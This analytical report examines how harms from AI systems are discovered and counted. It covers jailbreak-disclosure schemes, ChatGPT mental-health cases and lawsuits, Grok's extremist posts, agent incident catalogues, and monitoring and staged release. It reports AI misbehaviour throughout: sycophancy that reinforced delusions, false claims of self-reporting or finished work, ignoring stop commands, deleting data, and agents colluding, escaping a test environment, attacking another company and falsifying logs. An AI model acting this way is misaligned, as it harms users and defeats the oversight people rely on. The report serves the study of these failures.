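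Longpre and colleagues built a common form, also called FLARE-AI, with six required questions and others that appear only where they apply. A single report can then go to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the system in July 2026, when it was a working demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

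The strongest reason for sharing reports is that a jailbreak of one developer's model often works on others. Zhu and colleagues estimate that warning a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. A confidentiality agreement with the first developer may also forbid the researcher from warning the rest, who would then learn of the weakness only when someone else found it. Software security has handled a similar problem since 1988 through CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that can review a flaw report and arrange disclosure to all affected companies. The university has connected FLARE-AI to this process.

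Researchers also want legal protection. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and promises not to pursue people who report security flaws in good faith may not cover jailbreaks. A researcher who fears losing an account or being sued has a good reason not to report a jailbreak. The developer may also worry that a record of the report could later help an injured person show that it had known of the danger.

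Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a published standard and warn every affected developer. It would keep the details secret for a limited time while developers fixed the problem, after which the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. The fix times would be valuable, but the counts would mostly reflect which models attracted the most attackers unless the clearinghouse also recorded how many hours people had spent looking for jailbreaks.

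Both authors have a personal stake in the question. Barton-Cooper is one of the researchers whose reports went unanswered, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But their complaints are specific enough to check, and the comparison of the 12 reporting systems supports several of them.

### Floods of reports and the spread of methods

Making it easier to report flaws also makes it easier to send worthless reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) says that GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports. FLARE-AI's early questions help to sort reports, but a language model can fill in a form as easily as it can write an email.

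Reports of jailbreaks should be easier to check than reports of most other flaws, because a developer can run the submitted prompt and see what happens. Anthropic's public challenge relied on automatic grading, with few errors that affected the outcome. This kind of checking would work less well for a vague complaint that a model had become manipulative, because no single prompt would show whether the complaint was true.

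A more serious objection is that collecting jailbreaks could help spread them. If a researcher publishes a working method before the developer has fixed the weakness, anyone can use it, and each additional company that receives the method is another place it could leak from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They object to agreements that also prevent researchers from describing their work in general terms after a fix, or from warning governments and other developers. Their clearinghouse would check who its contributors were, but it would still hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an obvious target for thieves.

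Google objects that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a programme built around individual reports is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 supports them on speed, since it took less than three weeks. But Anthropic was under pressure from a government order, and the repair targeted one narrow technique and blocked more harmless requests. A developer that made a similar repair for every minor report could end up with something like the 2025 prototype, which nobody broke but which was too restrictive to use.

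## Mental health crises in ChatGPT: harm that surfaced through families, reporters and courts

Unlike people who jailbreak a model, many ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality in 2025 did not know that the chatbot had misbehaved. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had told ChatGPT he was suicidal, died before his parents saw the conversations. OpenAI and the public learned about such cases largely from relatives, journalists and lawyers, often months later.

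### How the cases came to light

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of the danger before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him during extended conversations.

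Messages about ChatGPT's effect on particular people began to arrive in March 2025, including the delighted emails to Altman. That month, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that her son had suffered a "delusional breakdown", according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Raine died on 11 April. On 25 April, police shot and killed Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders. Nolan (2025) recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Taylor had come to believe OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software, and that ChatGPT's first replies to his threats of violence appeared to encourage him.

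The New York Times published a long report on such users on 13 June, and by 5 August Time (2025) described a growing number of accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in November that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

OpenAI also heard about problems from users' relatives, some of whom were its own employees. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave an internal talk in June about protecting vulnerable users, and colleagues then told him about the difficult experiences of their families and friends. That summer OpenAI publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare.

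Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025, 137 days after his death. In the *Raine v. OpenAI complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to The Decoder, it argued in court that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company adds that the complaint used selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

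More suits followed. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) records seven in California that November. By February 2026 a court had combined some of the cases into one proceeding. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue. The attorneys general of eight more states sued in their own courts on 14 October, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

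Lawsuits produce evidence about a model slowly. GPT-4o was no longer ChatGPT's default when the Raines sued, and OpenAI retired it while the case was still in court. That evidence is also one-sided until the other party answers. But a lawsuit can make long stretches of a private conversation public, which ratings and news stories usually don't.

### Why users and relatives couldn't raise the alarm

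People with a delusion can't report it as one, because they believe it. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Within weeks he believed he had discovered a formula that the fate of the world depended on. While he believed this, he would have had every reason to give ChatGPT a thumbs-up. His conversation totaled more than a million words over 300 hours. He escaped the belief after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

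Once he understood what had happened, Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chats. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, told Nolan that the replies were largely generic or misdirected. They included advice on personalisation settings, and support staff did not pass the case to the safety team. Brooks's report was detailed and first-hand, so the failure was OpenAI's.

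ChatGPT had also told Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI by submitting "multiple critical flags", and that people there would review the conversation. It could not file such reports. The claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it was true. A user who believed it might reasonably see no need to contact OpenAI, so this fault could go unreported.

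Relatives can often see that someone has changed, but they can't tell why unless they read the chats. The Raines say they learned of ChatGPT's part only because they searched their son's devices after he died. Other families may lack the password or never think to look. Families who do read the chats may overestimate the chatbot's role, because a transcript contains everything it said and leaves out most of the rest of the person's life. OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

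Some of those affected have since joined a support group for people who formed unhealthy attachments to chatbots or had breaks with reality (Michigan Public, 2026). Members can compare experiences and notice a pattern, as users did with flattering replies in April 2025, but only after they have recovered enough to join.

### Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which states that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company said it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but that recent cases made it important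 to do so sooner. The lawsuit and the publicity probably affected the timing, but OpenAI already knew of the weakness.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the model's replies didn't become less safe as the conversation went on. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives a dangerous reply to 1 in 1,000 messages from people in crisis, regardless of conversation length. A test of 100 single messages would have a 90% chance of finding no dangerous replies. A person who sent 1,000 such messages would have a 63% chance of receiving at least one. If the rate rose to 1 in 100 after the first 500 messages, the person would almost certainly receive one.

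The later *Raine v. OpenAI first amended complaint* uses OpenAI's own test results to argue that the company had judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated questions. GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions on tests that consisted of one harmful question and one answer. It scored 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation, which OpenAI published with GPT-5. Conversation length probably explains only part of the gap, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the newer tests. Even so, GPT-4o's perfect score on single questions was clearly a poor predictor of its score on longer conversations.

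OpenAI could therefore have found at least part of this fault before release by simulating long conversations with people in distress, as it now does. In October 2025 it reported more than 95% reliability on long conversations that it had selected as likely to cause failures, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes further tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. However, also in October 2025, Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised GPT-5's advice but found that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

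Later in 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", notes on earlier signs of risk that the model can consider when it answers. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. OpenAI also reported that graders gave the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a summary could still misstate what a person in crisis had said.

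### Did OpenAI's systems flag Raine's messages?

The most serious factual claim in the Raine complaint is that OpenAI's own system had detected the danger. The parents allege that it flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet the system never stopped a conversation. They also say it scored his final photograph, which showed how he intended to die, at 0% for self-harm risk.

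It is unclear how the family's lawyers got these numbers. The complaint refers to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use, so the lawyers may have run the chats through it after his death. If so, OpenAI had a tool that could have flagged the messages but may not have used it that way at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.

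OpenAI's defence is better evidence that ChatGPT had detected signs of risk as they appeared. Claims Journal (2025) reports that, according to the company's lawyers, ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If so, the model repeatedly responded to apparent danger, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have received an alert. Adler found something similar in the Brooks case. According to Futurism, he ran the chats through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He concluded that the company could have detected ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that this signal was disconnected from the rest of its safety work.

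In such a case, even with better detection, someone has to decide how many flags call for action and what the action should be. OpenAI had made those decisions for threats to other people. It sent conversations containing such threats to a small team that could ban the user and, if the danger was imminent, refer the case to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

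Counting flags for each person would probably have worked better than judging one message at a time. By April, according to the amended complaint, Raine was having more than 300 chats a day, up from a few dozen in January. The number of his messages flagged each week rose about eightfold, but his use of ChatGPT grew at roughly the same pace, so the share of messages flagged may hardly have changed. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary messages. Someone who sends 2,100 a week would get about two false flags, and 20 would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Errors aren't always independent, and a novelist writing about suicide could get 20 false flags in an evening, so a person would still need to check the flagged messages.

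OpenAI later estimated that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 1% with the most worrying histories would take about 50 reviewers. Some users would also hide their intentions if they knew that someone might read the chat, or would confide in a chatbot with no such checks.

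OpenAI has since started searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can receive alerts, a feature the company announced after the Raines sued.

### OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first figures on how common such conversations were. Platformer converted these figures into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

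| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The message figure for suicide also uses a broader definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

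To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem, had clinicians review the guides, and analysed a sample of conversations from after the release of GPT-5. It called the results an initial analysis that might change materially. False positives are the main difficulty, as with scans for rare misuse. Suppose 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system finds 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.046% of everyone else, fewer than 1 person in 2,000, the estimate will be about 0.07%, and roughly two thirds of the people counted will have been flagged by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of real cases.

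Some crises are probably missed too, because some people hide their distress and mania can look like enthusiasm. OpenAI gives the example of a user who cheerfully says they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown them they are invincible.

The February 2026 update put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new figures for the share showing signs of a mental health crisis. If the earlier shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. That is doubtful, because OpenAI had changed the model and expected its measurements to change as well.

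None of these shares shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Mental illness is common, and Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Many people in crisis will use a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of users, even if it never harms any of them. The shares could even rise if a chatbot became more helpful and more people in distress confided in it as a result.

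Studies of users have had the same difficulty. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Columbia University researchers quoted in Columbia Magazine say larger studies are needed to verify that chatbots are fueling psychosis. A developer could learn more by randomly assigning users to either a more validating or a less validating version and comparing how often signs of delusion later appeared, but it would be hard to justify giving anyone a version it suspected of causing harm. OpenAI may already hold some of this data, because its A/B test of the April 2025 update gave a very flattering version to only some users.

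The developer's responsibility depends more on how often ChatGPT responded badly to people in distress. OpenAI reported that a GPT-5 update had cut undesired replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it didn't report how common they had been. If ChatGPT had mishandled conversations with 2% of the 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning, a 65% cut would reduce the number from 24,000 to 8,400. If it had mishandled 0.1%, the number would fall from 1,200 to 420. The error rates on OpenAI's published tests don't show which percentage is closer to the truth, because the company filled those tests with hard cases.

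The cases in the press can't settle it either. For every person the Times found, about 11,000 users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week. ChatGPT probably didn't harm most of those users, but reporters probably missed many people it did harm.

### Grok's public posts

Grok, the chatbot made by xAI (now SpaceXAI), replies to people in public on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Users circulated the posts within hours. xAI deleted many of them and stopped Grok's written replies on X the same day. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed a software change that was live for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. By comparison, eight months passed between the first flagged messages alleged in the Raine complaint and the lawsuit that made them public.

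Grok's posts were public, so people other than the user who prompted them could read them and object. Some users were deliberately provoking Grok and enjoyed the results, so they had little reason to complain. Nobody had to hand over a private conversation or persuade a support team that it was real, and xAI could see the same evidence as its critics.

However, visibility explains only part of the difference in speed. Readers can recognise praise of Hitler from one post, whereas many of ChatGPT's replies to Brooks would have looked merely enthusiastic on their own. The flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update was also obvious from a single answer, and it became publicly known within days, although the replies were private. Even if Brooks's million words had been public from the start, few strangers would have read far enough to see what was happening.

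People in crisis also need privacy, so a developer can't just publish their chats, but it can arrange for someone else to learn of the danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a feature on 7 May. An adult can nominate a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. The feature is optional, and a user who already believes that only ChatGPT understands them has little reason to turn it on.

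## Agents that overstepped their instructions: public posts and incident catalogues

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as editing files, running programs or managing an inbox. If it deletes a company's database, somebody will probably notice within hours. Programmers also have less reason than people in a mental health crisis to keep what happened private, and many like to talk about spectacular failures.

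Other faults are easy to miss because people use agents to avoid doing the work themselves and often don't check it closely. An agent can report that it has finished a job when it hasn't, or reach a plausible result by a shortcut its user wouldn't have allowed. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, which summarises research by the testing organisation METR, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to its task, then widened the margin of error around its own estimate so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". A user who received that estimate would have had no reason to complain, as with GPT-5.1's calculator hacking.

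### How 3.4 million posts became 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for evidence of such behaviour between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which has to meet only half of that definition, as when an agent openly ignores an instruction or hides what it is doing.

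| Stage of filtering | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mentioned AI along with a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model thought might be relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The cheap model had instructions to keep anything borderline, so most of the 183,420 posts were not strong candidates. Merging posts about the same case mattered because some stories spread widely. One case, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails and ignored several commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

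A score of 5 meant that the post contained a transcript or screenshot and that misbehaviour was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. The evidence could still be partial, the behaviour minor or the poster's credibility in some doubt. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The evidence is unusually good because the maintainer wrote his own account and the owner later released the agent's instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

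Most of the deceptions were more mundane. In one, Claude told a user that it had saved files to disk, and repeated this when the user twice asked it to check. It had kept the material only in its working memory, so the user lost the data when the software condensed that memory. Nobody would have posted about this if the data had survived. The researchers found no clear case in which a model's stated reasoning differed from its real reasoning, and suggest such cases may be too subtle for users to notice.

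### Were the incidents genuine?

The researchers looked into the background of some cases but relied mainly on Claude to judge whether a post was authentic. They told it to give lower scores to jokes, advertising and behaviour the user had provoked, to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, and to exclude experiments. Links to shared chats are hard to fake, unlike screenshots.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. Claude therefore read the posts about as experts would, but neither Claude nor the experts could tell whether the events had happened. Fifty-two posts are also too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters because so few posts qualified. If Claude had wrongly given a qualifying score to 1 in 500 of the 183,420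 posts, about 370 of the 895 qualifying posts would be mistakes.

Some of the evidence is an AI system admitting fault when the user confronted it. These confessions are weak evidence because a sycophantic model may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. Even an authentic transcript may show incompetence rather than deliberate disobedience. For example, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's whole drive after a request to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstanding could explain many of the most harmful cases. The user loses the files either way, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

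The count also includes some repeats. The researchers counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents. By their own descriptions, though, one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and another was a follow-up about the same erased code. The deletion appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, before the study began. A few repeats hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the dates record when people posted, not when the incidents happened.

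### What explains the fivefold rise?

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of incidents posted on X depends on how much work agents do, how often they misbehave, how often users notice, and how often those users post evidence. If agents did two and a half times as much work and users became twice as likely to post evidence, the count would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved the same way.

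Shaffer Shane and colleagues controlled for the general level of discussion. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. In a regression on daily counts, incidents grew by about 47% a month before the researchers adjusted for these two trends and about 27% a month after. At the adjusted rate, incidents would rise 2.6-fold over the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. The adjustment may be too large, since worse behaviour by agents would itself cause more discussion, but it suggests that a good part of the 4.9-fold increase came from people talking more about the subject.

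The study did not control for the number of users or agents, or for how much work the agents did. All three probably grew quickly. OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models better suited to agent work during the study. People may also have given agents riskier jobs, as an expert quoted by Common Dreams suggested. For example, an agent that manages someone's email can delete messages, which it couldn't do if it were only able to suggest code.

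The controls only partly account for changes in people's willingness to post. Someone whose agent ignored an instruction in October might not have posted about it. By late February, after the email and matplotlib stories had spread, the same person would have known that others found such incidents interesting. Merging posts about the same event removes repeated coverage, but not any other cases that the coverage prompted people to share. A popular post can increase the number of complaints even when there is no new fault, which made some waves of complaints about Claude hard to interpret.

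Later figures also suggest that the count depends on more than the agents' behaviour. The same think tank now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which still relies on posts on X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July. If its methods are similar to the study's, the monthly count roughly halved between early March and June, then recovered in July. It is unlikely that agents were half as common or half as badly behaved by June. OpenAI disclosed a widely reported attack by its own agents in July, so publicity may have contributed to the recovery.

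The study is therefore good evidence that people were posting more incidents, and reasonable evidence that more were happening, but weak evidence that a given agent had become more likely to misbehave on a given task. The researchers say much the same, and add that their method can't show how many tasks agents performed in total, which is needed to calculate a rate. Developers know how many tasks their agents perform and could publish the incident rate for each model.

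Despite its faults, the search on X found far more incidents than news-based lists did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held only a small fraction of their incidents. The OECD's monitor, which also relies on news stories, recorded the July total of more than 300 incidents as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The press also covers incidents unevenly. The AI Incident Database has 12 reports about the OpenAI agents' attack in July, but only one about an OpenAI research agent that reportedly broke into an internal chip-design server.

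### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller list with more detail about each case. It contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. The total was still 44 when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* after the July 2026 attack.

METR scores each incident on two axes:

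- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, for example by using resources it was not meant to have.
- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions, for example by lying to the user.

Each axis has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest level, the agent stays within its task. At the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each level.

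Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

These proportions don't describe agents in general. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the ones it found most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Two companies anonymously supplied at least one of the remaining two. Anthropic's models dominate the public part of the list because Anthropic published the most detail, and a company that published nothing would have no incidents there.

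### Would a successful cover-up be on the list?

METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. This matters most for the finding that no agent had effectively erased the evidence. Suppose 1,000 serious incidents occur, agents hide 100 of them completely, and METR learns of 5% of the rest. Its catalogue will have 45 incidents, none with effective erasure. If agents had hidden none, it would have 50, also with no effective erasure. A reader of the catalogue couldn't tell which had happened.

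Failed attempts are more informative because they leave traces. If agents were becoming able to cover their tracks, clumsy attempts should appear before, or at least alongside, successful ones. Investigators have since found many clumsy attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found that agents had deliberately falsified records in more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications were easy to spot and seemed to be trials of the method. Agents also tried to alter logs afterwards, but the investigators saw no successful change to the underlying records.

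That last result is somewhat reassuring, but the investigators relied on the same records that a successful agent would have changed. Evidence from elsewhere would be a better check, because an agent that erases its own log usually can't erase the log of a website it visited. Transluce, a research organisation, has begun to publish cases based on traces that agents leave on the public internet. In some of the cases in its *Incident Investigations*, nobody knows which model was involved or who was running it.

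The owners of other systems may not notice anything either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at the end of July that AI systems Anthropic was testing had hacked into three outside companies undetected earlier in the year. Days later, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), two outside testing organisations disclosed more cases, including 19 unsanctioned actions recorded by the UK AI Security Institute. The number of known incidents rose partly because people looked for them.

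### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes help estimate how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch.

Suppose that a developer's users report 40 incidents in a month, its automated monitor finds 50, and 10 incidents are on both lists (all invented figures). The monitor found a quarter of the incidents that users reported. If it also finds a quarter of all incidents, its 50 must be a quarter of the total:

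estimated total = 40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The two lists contain 80 different incidents, so about 120 would be missing from both. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 50, because few incidents appear on both lists.

The calculation assumes that the monitor is no more likely to find incidents that users reported than incidents they didn't. That will be false if users and the monitor both tend to catch dramatic cases. The next table keeps the totals of 40, 50 and 10 but divides the incidents into deleted files and false claims that work was finished.

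| Invented figures | Deleted files | False claims | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 25 | 875 | 900 |
| Reported by users | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Found by the monitor | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| On both lists | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The true total is now 900, but the formula still gives 200. Nine of the ten shared incidents are deletions, which both users and the monitor usually catch. The lists miss more than nine in ten of the false claims, but the large overlap makes them appear to cover most incidents of every kind.

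If staff can sort the incidents by kind, they can estimate each kind separately. That gives 15 × 15 / 9 = 25 deletions and 25 × 35 / 1 = 875 false claims. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on a single incident that appears on both lists. With two such incidents, the estimate would have been about 440, and with none, staff could not have made an estimate. No version of the method can count incidents that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as one in which the agent destroyed the evidence and the user suspected nothing.

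Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If staff fail to recognise five of the ten matches, the formula gives 400 instead of 200. This is likely when reports are anonymous screenshots. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding agent incidents and that structured details, such as the user's prompts, would help reveal causes. These details would also help staff recognise duplicates.

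The method wouldn't work on the X study and METR's catalogue, because few incidents could have appeared on both lists. The X study excluded experiments, while much of METR's catalogue comes from tests or from inside companies. OpenAI has a more suitable pair of lists for its own staff's use of coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that an automated monitor covered tens of millions of the agents' tasks over five months. According to the report, it flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as cases they hadn't reported.

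If the monitor had caught every case that employees reported, the simple formula would estimate that it had missed nothing. The reliability of that estimate depends on the number of reported cases. With 30, by the rule of three, the monitor could still miss up to about 10% of similar cases. The comparison would not cover faults that employees couldn't see. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own red teaming, and none at the highest level, which is meant for things like coherent scheming. OpenAI could test whether the monitor detects concealment by having an agent try to hide its actions in a controlled test and measuring how often the monitor flags them.

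Public lists certainly miss many incidents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, hundreds of times as many as METR had catalogued. Many of these may be minor or near-copies of one another. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

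### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also learn from real use before releasing a model to the public, by giving it to a few people and watching closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring.

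This falls between testing and full release. The tasks are real, so they include situations that test designers didn't think of. The group is small enough for the developer to monitor all of its work, count the tasks and ask people what happened. The developer can also withdraw the model without disrupting millions of customers.

Such a trial can miss rare faults because of its small scale. If 500 employees each give an agent 10 tasks a day, the agent will do 100,000 tasks in 20 working days, which is probably too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million tasks. After release, with 10 million tasks a day, the same fault would occur about ten times a day.

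Employees are also unusual users. They know the model is experimental, they often have the skill to spot a bad shortcut, and they seldom bring it the kinds of problems a lonely teenager would. Selected customers are unusual too. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to a small group of major technology companies, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. OpenAI planned to initially reserve Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). These restrictions were mainly meant to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers. Security specialists can reveal a lot about how a model behaves on a company network, but little about how it treats a user with delusions.

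Early, restricted use can produce detailed evidence. Few people outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview, yet it accounts for 13 of METR's 44 incidents, more than any other model in the Anthropic reports that METR searched. Anthropic described what went wrong in the model's system card, whereas most of the millions of people who use other models never write anything down.

Limiting the number of users doesn't necessarily limit the harm agents can do. No customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. About 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt says that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been communicating through unsanctioned channels during training since May. An internal trial is safer than a public release only if the developer also restricts what the agents can reach and has a person or a reliable system monitor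 them.

A developer must then decide how long to run a quiet trial before giving more people access. By the rule of three, 300,000 tasks without a failure would give 95% confidence that the fault occurs less than once in 100,000 tasks. The 500 employees would need 12 weeks to complete that many. If the monitor caught only half of all failures, they would need 24 weeks, which is a long time to hold back a model while competitors are releasing theirs.

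## Mandatory incident reports and the record of drug safety

Most of what the public knows about misbehaving agents comes from companies that chose to disclose it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to report the most serious incidents to a public authority. Drug companies have had similar duties for decades. Researchers have measured how many drug side effects go unreported, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI incidents.

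### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds.

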